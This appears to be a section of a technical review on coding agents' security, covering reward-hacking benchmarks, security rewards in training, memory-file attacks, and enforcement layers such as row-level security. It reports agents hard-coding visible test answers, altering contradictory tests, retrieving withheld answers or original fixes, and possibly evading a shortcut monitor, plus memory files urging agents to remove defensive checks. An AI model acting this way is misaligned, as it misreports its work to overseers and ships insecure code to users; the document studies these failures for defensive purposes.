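*SpecBench* measures how far an agent's success on visible tests overstates its success on hidden ones. Its 30 tasks range from a program that reads a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires. The benchmark defines the reward hacking gap for code $c$ as

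$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{visible}}(c) - s_{\text{hidden}}(c),$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed. All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the hidden results varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size was a rough predictor ($R^2 = 0.21$). Weaker models tended to have larger gaps.

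In one clear exploit, an agent asked to build a compiler delivered a program that recognised the visible test inputs and returned stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure selected the fake for its higher visible score. This swap raised the proxy and lowered the true objective, which fits Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable pair.

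Such exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed when combined. In a database task, for example, the code that grouped results couldn't handle columns from two joined tables. *SpecBench* counts this towards the reward hacking gap but describes it as "not the agent deliberately reward hacking". Some of the gap may just reflect difficulty, since the hidden tests use harder combinations of features. When the researchers added similar combinations to the visible tests, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, rose by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely changed on several others.

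*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) leaves less room for an innocent explanation. It changes existing programming tasks so that a test contradicts the written specification, and tells the agents to follow the specification. A solution that does so can't pass the test. In the invoice service, the equivalent would be a specification that lets only the owner and the accountant download an invoice, and a test that requires Mallory's download to succeed.

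GPT-5 passed 76% of SWE-bench tasks modified so that one expected result was wrong, and 54% of those modified so that two tests contradicted each other. On short programming problems with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%. The agents passed by altering the tests or by writing code that handled the test cases as special cases. A few may have mistaken a single changed result for a real requirement, which could partly explain why the 76% rate is higher than the 54% rate, but that mistake can't explain passing two tests that contradict each other.

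The wording of the prompt had a large effect on cheating. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in more than 85% of cases when the prompt only forbade changes to the tests. When the prompt also included an instruction to stop and explain any faulty test, the rate fell to 1%. Instructions helped much less on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 cheated in 54% of cases under a similarly strict prompt. Giving the model a way to flag a faulty task and end the run lowered that rate to 9%. The same option reduced cheating by Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

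These results make reminders harder to interpret as evidence. If a reminder improves security, that suggests the agent already had the knowledge. The improvement alone doesn't show whether the agent had overlooked the rule or was gaming the tests, because a reminder can either bring the rule to mind or indicate that it matters more than a test result.

Cheating can also make it hard to measure a model's abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a strategy the task forbids. On METR's standard agent harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of any public model so far. In some runs, it obtained information about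 hidden tests or expected answers that the task was meant to withhold. The estimate depended on how METR treated those runs:

| Runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| Left out | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and it believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often models cheat. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

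Newer models differ greatly in how often they cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The benchmark isn't limited to programming. Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11%, Muse Spark 1.3 had 39%, and Grok had 78%.

A model that cheats in this way isn't obviously more likely to leave out security checks. GPT-5.6 Sol had a high cheating rate in METR's evaluation, but it had the second-highest joint pass rate in LSCBench and gained more from the security reminder than any other model tested. Its cheating rate would be a poor guide to how often it omits security checks, though results from one model on two very different kinds of task can't rule out a common cause.

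### Whether omission counts as gaming

Some researchers would describe a missing ownership check as ordinary underspecification. The developer asked for a PDF download, said nothing about other users, and got what the request described. Human programmers also leave out rules that nobody mentions. Guo and colleagues treat such a vulnerability as the agent's own error, made while trying to meet the requirements. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) traces the errors to people, arguing that models trained on public code reproduce its insecurity. It cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same mistakes.

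This account is right only if the request left out the rule and human programmers given the same request would often fail to implement it too. The first condition holds for many of the flaws in this report, but not all. Tenzai's agents broke access rules that the prompts had stated, and half of Li and colleagues' DNS resolvers ignored a limit in the written specification. The second condition is plausible but unproven, because the benchmarks haven't given the same tasks to human programmers. Models could share mistakes because they learned from the same human code, or because similar training gave them similar habits.

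The opposing argument is that omission is specification gaming because selection on tests produced it. Omission clearly qualifies under the broad definition that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use, which ignores the agent's knowledge and motives. But that definition also covers a tired programmer who forgets a check and ships the code after the tests pass, so the label describes the outcome but explains little about its cause.

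A stronger version claims that training on tests made agents more likely to leave out checks. For that to happen, the omission must bring some advantage during training. Suppose a handler passes its functional tests whenever it has no ownership check. With a check, it fails them in a share $\varepsilon$ of attempts because the agent makes a mistake and refuses a legitimate user. The expected rewards are then

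$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{no check}] = 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{check}] = 1 - \varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is zero, code scores the same on the functional tests with or without the check, so training puts no pressure on the agent to drop the habit of checking. If $\varepsilon$ is even slightly positive, training favours leaving the check out, and no security test counteracts this. Any extra time or length the check requires would have the same effect if training penalised it.

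Agents sometimes write checks that are too strict. In a preliminary run by Guo and colleagues, a model wrote its own starting library, which led the agent to reject valid input and produced worse results than no guidance. In LSCBench, however, asking for secure code lowered the share of working code by at most 3.2 points and slightly raised it for two models, so $\varepsilon$ may be small for current models on such tasks. Even a small disadvantage could matter if training repeats it many times.

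Both accounts can be true. A user may leave a rule out of a request, and the model's developer may have left security out of the reward that shaped how the model handles such requests. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a badly specified task, so calling an omission "underspecification" doesn't show that it isn't gaming. To test the claim about training, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on functional tests alone and another on functional and security tests, and then compare how often each copy, and the model before this training, leaves out a rule that the request doesn't mention.

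## Training on test results, and adding security to the reward

Reinforcement learning from test results needs only programming tasks and tests for them. A model attempts a task, the test results determine a score called the reward, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely.

A common procedure, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. If $G$ attempts earn the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

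$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

A positive advantage makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose a model writes the invoice download handler four times. All four versions work, and one also checks ownership. If only functional tests count, each version gets a reward of 1. Every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead gives 0.5 for code that works but is insecure and 1 for code that is also secure. The mean reward is then 0.625, with a standard deviation of about 0.217. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the three insecure versions an advantage of about −0.58 each and the secure one about +1.73.

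The outcome depends on the rest of the group. SecureVibe gives −0.5 to code that fails the functional tests, which leads to cases like these:

| Four attempts | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Three insecure, one secure, all working | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| Three broken, one working but insecure | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| One broken, two working but insecure, one secure | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | −1.61, +0.23, +0.23, +1.15 |
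| Four working but insecure | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | no signal |

In the second row, training reinforces the insecure handler as strongly as the secure one in the first row, because it has the highest reward in its group. The last row shows that a security reward can't reinforce a protection that never appears in the model's attempts. In LSCBench, only 1 of 144 attempts on information exposure tasks both worked and was secure. At that rate, a group of eight attempts would contain a success about 5% of the time.

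### Whether training on functional tests lowers security

Functional tests can favour code without an ownership check, because a faulty check may refuse a legitimate user. If one of the four handlers has a check that wrongly refuses Alice and the other three have no check, the rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The handler with the check gets an advantage of −1.73, and the others get +0.58 each. Because the advantage applies to the whole attempt, training discourages the check as well as the mistake in it. Experiments would be needed to show whether this happens often enough to make a model less secure.

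None of the studies of coding agents described below measured how secure a model's code was before and after training on functional tests alone, so it is unclear whether such training makes agents' code less secure or just fails to make it more secure.

A partial answer comes from models that write short pieces of code. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters using SecCoderX, then repeated the training without the security part of the reward. Training without that part barely changed how often the model gave secure answers, from 47.6% to 48.1%, while training with it raised the figure to 54.0%. But the rest of the reward was for code that resembled the untrained model's own answers, not for passing tests, so a large change in security from that part alone would have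 been surprising.

### What secure runs have in common

Before choosing what to train, Wang, Peng and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a weaker model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on SusVibes. They searched the records of both models' runs for security planning (naming a risk and a response to it), security coding (writing a protection) and security testing (checking a security property). An activity counted as on target if it addressed the weakness the benchmark tested for. On tasks where both models wrote working code, Qwen was less than half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to do on-target planning and testing.

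Security work in general was a poor predictor of success. Among 166 working solutions from GPT-5.6 Sol, on-target testing correlated at +0.20 with passing the security tests, while security testing of any kind correlated at −0.19. For coding, the correlations were +0.47 for on-target work and −0.12 for security work of any kind, though the −0.12 could be chance. Kimi-K3's work on the YAML import illustrates the difference, since it tested a corrupt archive but not a hostile one. The negative correlation for testing may arise because agents test more when a task is hard, so it doesn't show that irrelevant tests do harm. The positive correlation for coding is also less informative than it looks, because code with the right protection tends to pass a test for it.

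### SecureVibe's training

SecureVibe starts with imitation, in which Qwen 3.5 35B learns to reproduce successful runs by a larger model, MiniMax M2.7. The runs come from four kinds of task:

- The model writes a feature from an ordinary description, with only a general security reminder.
- The model writes a feature and also learns which weakness to avoid.
- The model reads a feature description and picks the weaknesses it invites from a list of CWE types.
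- The model writes a security test, which must fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the fixed code.

For the first two kinds, the researchers kept only runs whose code worked and was secure. The full set had 1,648 examples, including 205 about planning or testing. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on 1,670 examples of coding alone.

They then tried two ways of training the model further. One was reinforcement learning with the rewards described above, using only groups in which the rewards differed and at least one was positive. The other used hints. The same model plays a student, who sees the ordinary request $x$, and a teacher, who also sees security hints $h$. The student writes an attempt $y$, and training reduces the difference between the two at every step:

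$$\sum_{t} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, h, y_{<t})\ \big\|\ \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

$y_{<t}$ is what the student has written before step $t$, $\pi$ gives the probabilities of what comes next, and $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In the download handler, the student might be about to return the PDF straight after loading the invoice. With the hint that outsiders can guess invoice numbers, the teacher would give an ownership check a higher probability at that point, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student can therefore learn from an attempt even if every attempt in the group is insecure. In the main experiments, the researchers combined the hints with the reward from tests.

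Two of the benchmarks supplied the training tasks. PatchEval-Gen asks for features in real projects, and AutoBaxBench asks for complete web backends. The results on tasks outside the imitation set, averaged over three runs, were:

| Training | PatchEval-Gen: works | Works and is secure | AutoBaxBench: works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 13.3% | 33.7% | 18.5% |
| Imitation, coding only | 54.7% | 10.0% | 43.4% | 24.1% |
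| Imitation, all four kinds of task | 62.0% | 12.7% | 47.7% | 32.2% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 60.7% | 14.0% | 51.0% | 33.9% |
| The same, then hints | 60.0% | 15.3% | 46.8% | 32.9% |

On AutoBaxBench, the share of working code that was secure rose from 55% to between 67% and 70% with the full recipe. On PatchEval-Gen, security changed by no more than about three tasks in a hundred. Imitating secure code alone may have lowered security there slightly, and the planning and testing examples seem to have made up for most of that. The last two rows need some caution, because the further training apparently used the same 100 and 420 tasks that the researchers then used to measure the results.

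SusVibes and BaxBench are better tests because the model didn't train on them. The best version's rate of working code rose 13.6 points on SusVibes, and its joint pass rate, which counts code that is both working and secure, rose 6.9 points on BaxBench. The gains extended to types of weakness absent from training. On the 78 SusVibes tasks with these weaknesses, the joint pass rate rose from 7.7% to 19.2% with hints (from 6 tasks to 15) and to 15.4% with reinforcement learning. On the 140 BaxBench tasks with these weaknesses, it rose from 10.7% to 17.9% with reinforcement learning but only to 13.6% with hints. The hint-trained model wrote working code more often on those BaxBench tasks, but the share of its working code that was secure stayed at 34%.

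The number of successful attempts during training probably explains much of the difference between the two methods. During reinforcement learning, about 30% of the attempts on AutoBaxBench were both working and secure, compared with 15% on PatchEval-Gen. None of the attempts involving unsafe file uploads was both, and the hint-trained model did better on that weakness.

The success rate on SWE-bench Verified, which measures ordinary programming and has no security tests, rose from 60.9% to between 63.4% and 65.0%. Hints reduced functionality slightly compared with imitation alone, although the differences on the two training benchmarks were within about two points. Naming the weakness barely helped, so the researchers used hints with concrete attack inputs and the expected secure behaviour. Writing such hints requires a person or another model that already understands the vulnerability in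 each training task.

Wang, Peng and colleagues also report that SecureVibe has a smaller gap between its functional and joint pass rates on SusVibes than GPT-5.6 Sol does. The gap alone is a weak measure of security, since a model that never writes working code has a gap of zero.

### Producing security tests in bulk

Both the reward and the selection of examples depend on security tests, and most projects have few of them. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates such tests from past vulnerability fixes. A language model first writes down the security invariant that the vulnerability broke, then lists ways to attack it, including other entry points and input encodings. Finally, it writes tests that carry out those attacks and check that they have no effect.

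Testing the effect of an attack leaves the programmer free to choose the defence. For the invoice service, a test that checks only whether Mallory's response contains Alice's invoice accepts both a 403 and a 404. Accepting different defences also matters in training, because if a test wrongly rejected the one secure handler in the group of four, all four rewards would be 0.5 and the group would provide no training signal.

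AuraForge runs each set of tests on both the vulnerable and fixed versions of the code, in environments that the model writing the tests can't control. It keeps the set only if both runs finish without errors and at least one test fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the fixed one. This produced 679 tasks from 344 projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, covering 177 CWE types.

The researchers compared the generated tests with those written by the projects' own developers on 2,450 working solutions from agents:

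| Tests | Vulnerable solutions rejected | Secure solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Written by developers | 98.3% | 16.7% |
| Generated by AuraForge | 98.6% | 2.8% |

The two sets of tests agreed on 2,271 solutions, and the researchers took the shared verdict as correct. They settled the other 179 by running attacks and checking the verdicts by hand. If both sets missed a vulnerability, the solution would count as secure, so the detection rates of about 98% may be too high. The lower rate of false alarms is better supported. Most false alarms from the developers' tests came from tests that required a detail of the historical fix.

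Agents can also pass by finding the original code. The researchers examined 5,174 runs on SusVibes in which agents had access to the project's history and the internet but were told not to retrieve the original solution. The agents retrieved and used it in 16% of the runs, mostly from the history. AuraForge therefore deletes the history and any installed copies of the missing code, and blocks internet access. It also adds the security tests only after the agent has finished.

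To test the value of the tasks for training, the researchers had Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, imitate solutions by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash that passed both kinds of test:

| Training examples chosen with | SusVibes: works | Works and is secure | JavaScript and TypeScript: works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.9% | 2.1% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Developers' tests | 22.0% | 4.8% | 32.9% | 6.1% |
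| Generated tests | 28.0% | 5.9% | 36.6% | 8.5% |

Training clearly helped the model write working code. On the joint rate, generated tests beat developers' tests by only two tasks out of 186 on SusVibes and two out of 82 on the other benchmark. This advantage may also reflect the number of tests rather than their quality, because developers' tests were available for only about half of the 679 tasks. The study used the tests to select examples for imitation and left using them as rewards in reinforcement learning to future work.

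### A learned detector as the reward

SecCoderX gets its security reward from a second language model that judges whether the code is vulnerable, so it doesn't need security tests. Wu, Du and colleagues trained this 8-billion-parameter detector on records of real vulnerabilities and their fixes. They also generated 24,000 programming requests, each designed to lead a model to write code with a particular type of weakness, and told the detector which type to look for.

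In early experiments for *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded code only for the absence of defects. The model learned to produce empty programs or comments, which contain no vulnerabilities for a detector to find. The researchers therefore added unit tests to the reward.

SecCoderX has no unit tests for its 24,000 requests, so it compares each answer with the one the model gave before training. The detector gives 2 points for code it considers secure and 0 otherwise. Code gets 1 point if its length is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the old answer, and loses up to 2 points outside that range. There is 1 point for correct formatting, and a final term combines security with similarity:

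$$r_{\text{combined}} = r_{\text{detector}} \cdot r_{\text{length}} \cdot (1 + \text{similarity}),$$

where the similarity of the code's structure ranges from 0 to 1. If the original download handler was the old answer, and the repaired one has a similarity of 0.9, the points work out as follows:

| Answer | Format | Detector | Length | Combined term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty code | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 | −3 |
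| Original handler without an ownership check | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Handler with the check added | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3.8 | 7.8 |

If the reward included only the format and detector points, the empty answer would score 3, the same as the repaired handler and more than the original. The length rule and the combined term remove that advantage.

But code can resemble the old answer without working. The comparison of structure ignores names, so a handler that calls `database.delete` where the original called `database.find` would look identical. On four collections of known vulnerabilities, the detector recognised 81% of the vulnerable samples on average, but about 41% of its alarms were false.

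The method still improved results modestly. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a combined measure of security and functionality rose from 32.5% to 35.8%, while functionality fell by about one point. Two older training methods lowered the combined measure to around 20% because their models wrote much less working code. Wu, Du and colleagues report a gain of about 10% relative to the starting score, which is 2 to 3.5 points across three models. One of their two benchmarks used a language model instead of tests to judge whether code worked.

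### Every security reward is another proxy

Adding security to the reward replaces one proxy with a broader one. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team argues that any automatic check only approximates what people want, and that training widens the gap as the model finds where the two differ. A good check would be practical at scale, faithful to people's intentions, and robust when a model is trained to score well on it. The team thinks most existing checks have only two of these qualities. Unit tests are practical at scale and fairly robust but cover little of what people want, language models that judge code are easier to fool, and human experts are too expensive.

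The Qwen Team's own experiments show how a test score can mislead, although they didn't measure security. The team trained a model on real programming problems, with and without a monitor that penalised shortcuts such as looking up the original fix. These are the averages on three benchmarks:

| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
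| Passes the tests with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passes the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who saw only the total would have chosen the model that cheated more. However, the team used the same monitor to train the model and to measure the result, so the model may have replaced some of its shortcuts with ones the monitor doesn't recognise. The team added new patterns to the monitor during training for this reason, and concludes that checks have to keep changing as models improve.

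Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, found the same problem with security rewards. They trained two small models with different rewards and measured the joint pass rate on 164 tasks with hidden tests. One reward used the static analysis by Yao and colleagues, and another used a learned model that scores security. The third, FALCON, runs the code against attacks that another model wrote in advance and uses fixed rules to detect signs of success, such as a planted secret in the output.

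| Security reward | Joint pass rate, 3 billion parameters | Joint pass rate, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Learned model | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Both of these | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and static analysis | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and learned model | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every model kept improving on its own training reward, but the smaller model's joint pass rate eventually fell when that reward came from static analysis or the learned model. This is the reversal that Skalse and colleagues use to define a hackable pair of rewards. Averaging the two rewards didn't help, perhaps because neither measures what the program does when it runs.

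A reward can also be useless without anyone exploiting it. The pilot evaluation of *SecureCodeRL* (2026) used the scanner Bandit for its security score. Bandit reported no issues, so every model got full marks. A security score that is the same for every attempt has no effect on the advantages.

During training, FALCON treats code as secure unless one of its attacks visibly succeeds, and Le and colleagues warn that a model could specialise in defeating the fixed set of attacks. FALCON's rules work best when a successful attack leaves an obvious trace. Mallory's download of Alice's invoice leaves none, so FALCON, like a fuzzer, would need the company's access rules to recognise it as an attack.

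### When cheating spreads beyond the tests

In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model that learns to exploit faulty rewards in coding environments can begin to misbehave in other ways too. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" when training on a narrow behaviour leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated situations.

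One proposed remedy is inoculation prompting, which instructs a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards, when that instruction is absent. A later paper, *Conditional misalignment* (2026), warns that common interventions can hide the problem behind contextual triggers. A model could behave well in ordinary evaluations but badly when a prompt resembles its training.

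Anthropic's result is most relevant to test tampering, where a model learns that defeating the tests earns a reward. A model that leaves out ownership checks may have learned nothing about cheating, so the result doesn't imply that it will misbehave elsewhere. But the result gives developers a reason to remove loopholes, such as a project history that contains the answer, before training begins. Discounting the affected scores afterwards would correct the measurement but wouldn't undo whatever the model had learned.

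## Stating, enforcing and reviewing security rules

Most people who use a coding agent can't change how it was trained, but they can tell it the security rules, enforce those rules somewhere it can't edit, and test and review the code it writes.

### Engineers who know the risks and don't mention them

The cheapest safeguard is to put the rule in the request, but engineers often leave it out even when they know it. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched 14 of them program with Google's Gemini command-line agent. Participants could add a feature, start a new project or fix a bug, and the task descriptions contained no security requirements. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, although some had just described the relevant risks in the interview. (One passage of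 the paper gives the number as 12 of the 14.)

The feature task was to let users update their profiles through a request that included a user ID. In one session, the agent's code didn't check that the ID belonged to the person sending the request, so anyone could change another user's profile by sending that user's ID. The participant noticed immediately. After the agent fixed a bug in another session, the participant asked it whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included a denial-of-service risk he hadn't thought of. The other 12 participants either didn't review the code for security or accepted vulnerable code. Neither experience nor familiarity with AI tools predicted who caught a problem.

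Bappy and colleagues blame the design of the tools, which present programming as describing functions. That is plausible, but they didn't watch the same engineers work without an agent. Some participants may also have taken the exercise less seriously than their jobs, and one said he wouldn't accept the same result at work. But the interview had just reminded everyone of security, so the omission may be more common in ordinary work.

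For the invoice service, a request that includes the rules could be this short:

```
Add a PDF download for invoices.
Only the invoice's owner and the company's accountant may download it.
Everyone else gets a 404, as if the invoice didn't exist.
Take the caller's identity from the login session, not from the request.
Add a test in which an outsider requests somebody else's invoice.
```

### Supplying requirements automatically

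Software can add some of the missing rules so that the engineer doesn't have to remember them. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) tested this with a catalogue of security requirements. A program that has no access to the tests compares the task's wording with the catalogue and returns the requirements that seem to apply, such as validating input or limiting the number of requests.

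In the first experiment, Claude Code wrote code for 59 Python tasks from the DualGauge benchmark, and another language model judged the test results. The second used 28 web backends from BaxBench, which runs real attacks. In the main BaxBench run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each backend in a single response.

| Result | DualGauge, without requirements | With requirements | BaxBench, without requirements | With requirements |
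|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all functional tests | 25 of 59 | 20 of 59 | 26 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| Passes all security tests | 26 of 59 | 46 of 59 | not comparable | not comparable |
| Works and is secure | 12 of 59 | 18 of 59 | 17 of 28 | 18 of 28 |

The gain on DualGauge's security tests was large, and on BaxBench the share of working backends that resisted every attack rose from 65% to 86%. But the joint results, which count only code that both works and is secure, improved much less, and neither improvement was statistically significant. In two further BaxBench runs with Claude Code, the joint count fell slightly, from 16 to 15 and from 18 to 16.

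In the main BaxBench run, six backends failed functional tests only when the model had the requirements. Two had ordinary bugs, and the other four were stricter than the tests allowed. For example, one required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used "pass1", and another rejected a login request because it contained an extra field. Refusing a five-character password is probably an improvement, but refusing requests that customers already send could break a working service. The task descriptions didn't settle whether a backend should do either.

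Strictness also makes the security results harder to interpret. Ten backends written with the requirements couldn't be fully assessed, compared with five written without them, mostly because they rejected input that the attacks needed. With BaxBench's own reminder, which names the weaknesses its tests check, 23 backends worked and were secure, five more than with the catalogue. The difference could be chance, and a developer wouldn't normally have such precise hints.

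Farinha wrote the catalogue and classified the failures alone, and no outside expert has reviewed its content. The catalogue also has gaps. In one task it supplied 41 requirements, but none covered text searches that an attacker can make extremely slow, and the backend failed the test for this weakness.

A general catalogue can't supply rules specific to one application, such as a rule that an accountant may read invoices but not delete them. LSCBench's general security reminder had the same limitation. In PRECEPT, too, specific guidance worked far better than general principles.

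### Rules in a project's memory file

A team can write its rules into a memory file, such as `CLAUDE.md`, which the agent loads at the start of every session. Engineers then don't have to repeat the rules, but the agent may still break them. Anyone who can change the file can add harmful instructions.

*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tested harmful memory files on 36 tasks in C and C++ projects. The files presented removing defensive checks as good engineering, with one version worded moderately and the other forcefully. The tests used Claude Code with one model and OpenCode, another agent, with two.

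The harmful files changed the share of secure code by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and four of the six changes were increases. In 204 comparisons of the same task with and without a harmful file, exactly one of the two programs was secure in 30 cases. The secure program was the one written with the file in 15 cases and the one written without it in the other 15. With one attempt per task, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, so it doesn't show that such files are harmless.

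The agents' messages weren't a reliable warning either. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages. OpenCode's mentions were almost all in its reasoning, which a developer may never read. In one run, OpenCode's DeepSeek model called the file an adversarial instruction, decided to ignore it, and still wrote insecure code.

Santos de Moura and colleagues didn't test files with instructions to write secure code. If forceful instructions to remove checks had little effect, a team shouldn't assume that instructions to add them will work. But a file that lists who may download an invoice gives the agent a fact it didn't have, which may matter more than general advice about programming style. Teams that use these files should at least review changes to them as carefully as changes to code.

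### Enforcing rules where the agent can't edit them

A rule in a prompt works only if the agent applies it every time. A team can instead enforce the rule in a separate layer, so an agent's mistake in a handler doesn't expose anything.

One such layer is the router, which connects web addresses to handlers. With deny-by-default routing, the router refuses every request to an address that has no access rule:

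```
GET    /invoices/{id}/pdf    requires read on invoice {id}
DELETE /invoices/{id}        requires delete on invoice {id}
GET    /invoices/{id}/csv    (no rule: refuse everyone)
```

If the agent adds the CSV export but omits the rule, Alice can't download her own file. Her acceptance test fails, so the agent has to address the omission. It might make the test pass by writing `requires login`, which would also give Mallory access. The router can't protect connections that bypass it, such as the unprotected WebSockets in DryRun's study.

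The database offers a layer further from the handlers, the row-level security that was inadequate in Lovable's generated sites. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, it could look like this:

```
ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY may_read ON invoices FOR SELECT
    USING (owner = app_user() OR app_user() = accountant());

CREATE POLICY may_delete ON invoices FOR DELETE
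    USING (owner = app_user());
```

The team defines `app_user()` to return the caller's identity and `accountant()` to return the accountant's. With these policies, the original download handler is safe. When Mallory requests invoice 1041, the database returns no row, and the handler responds with a 404 as if the invoice didn't exist. Nobody can edit or create invoices until someone writes policies for those actions.

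Row policies would neutralise four of the five faulty handlers described earlier. They would stop the unauthorised deletions in three of them, and in the fourth, the different error codes would no longer reveal which invoices exist. They wouldn't help with the cache, because a request answered from the cache never reaches the database. Row policies can also hide a bug. If a handler tries to delete a row that the policy protects, PostgreSQL deletes nothing and reports no error, so the handler may report to Mallory that the deletion succeeded.

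The protection depends on a few details outside the policies:

- The application has to set the caller's identity from the login session. If it copies the identity from the request, as in the profile feature above, Mallory can claim to be Alice.
- By default, PostgreSQL doesn't apply row policies to the owner of a table, so an application that connects as the owner bypasses them.
- PostgreSQL normally combines several policies for the same action with "or". An agent that can change the database could add a policy of `USING (true)` and open every row.

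The agent should therefore need a person's approval to change the policies. Several participants in Bappy and colleagues' study already restricted what their agents could change, though mostly to avoid unwanted edits.

A third option is a central permission service, which keeps the rules in one place. Handlers call it with queries such as `may(user, "read", invoice)`, but each handler still has to make the call, and make it correctly. In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) describe a case from OpenEMR, a medical records program. Its developers added a missing check on prescriptions, but the check used the permission name "prescriptions" where the central service used "rx". The fix stopped the attack but failed a test of legitimate access, and the developers corrected it two months later. If the service had allowed unknown permissions,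 the same mistake would have left the prescriptions unprotected, and probably nobody would have complained.

### When the enforced policy is wrong

All these layers enforce whatever policy somebody has written. Liu and colleagues describe the possible errors by comparing the intended policy $P$ with the policy $P_{\text{impl}}$ that the code implements. For a request $q$, the two kinds of error are

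$$\text{Vuln} = \{q : P(q) = \text{deny},\ P_{\text{impl}}(q) = \text{allow}\}$$

$$\text{Over} = \{q : P(q) = \text{allow},\ P_{\text{impl}}(q) = \text{deny}\}.$$

The first set contains the vulnerabilities, and the second contains the legitimate requests that the service wrongly refuses.

Suppose the database policy checks whether the caller works for the owner's company, not whether the caller is the owner. Six of the 20 combinations of caller and action are now vulnerabilities. A colleague can list, read, edit and delete Alice's invoices, and the accountant can edit and delete them. No legitimate request fails, and the service still refuses Mallory. Because the policy applies everywhere, the mistake affects the PDF, the CSV file and every later feature.

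### Deleting each check to test the tests

A test suite should notice if a permission check disappears. A team can find out by removing the checks one at a time:

```
for each permission check in the service:
    delete the check
    run all tests
    if every test passes:   report that no test covers this check
    restore the check
```

This is a form of mutation testing, in which testers introduce faults on purpose to see whether the tests catch them. For the invoice service, assume that the 20 tests of caller and action read invoices only as PDFs. The results would be:

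| Deleted check | Six tests of allowed actions | All 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Listing invoices | all pass | some fail |
| PDF download | all pass | some fail |
| CSV export | all pass | all pass |
| Editing | all pass | some fail |
| Deletion | all pass | some fail |

The 20 tests cover every check except the one on the CSV export, so the suite needs a test in which Mallory requests a CSV file. Anchors like those in SCAFFOLD-CEGIS reject edits that remove a known protection, whereas this procedure shows whether any test would fail if the protection were removed.

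A thorough trial of the tests weakens and moves checks as well as removing them. Replacing the ownership check with a check that the caller has logged in would show whether the tests catch weakening, and moving a check below the deletion it guards would show whether they catch the wrong order. The tests also have to send real requests, because an agent could otherwise satisfy the procedure with a test that searches the source code for `may_read`.

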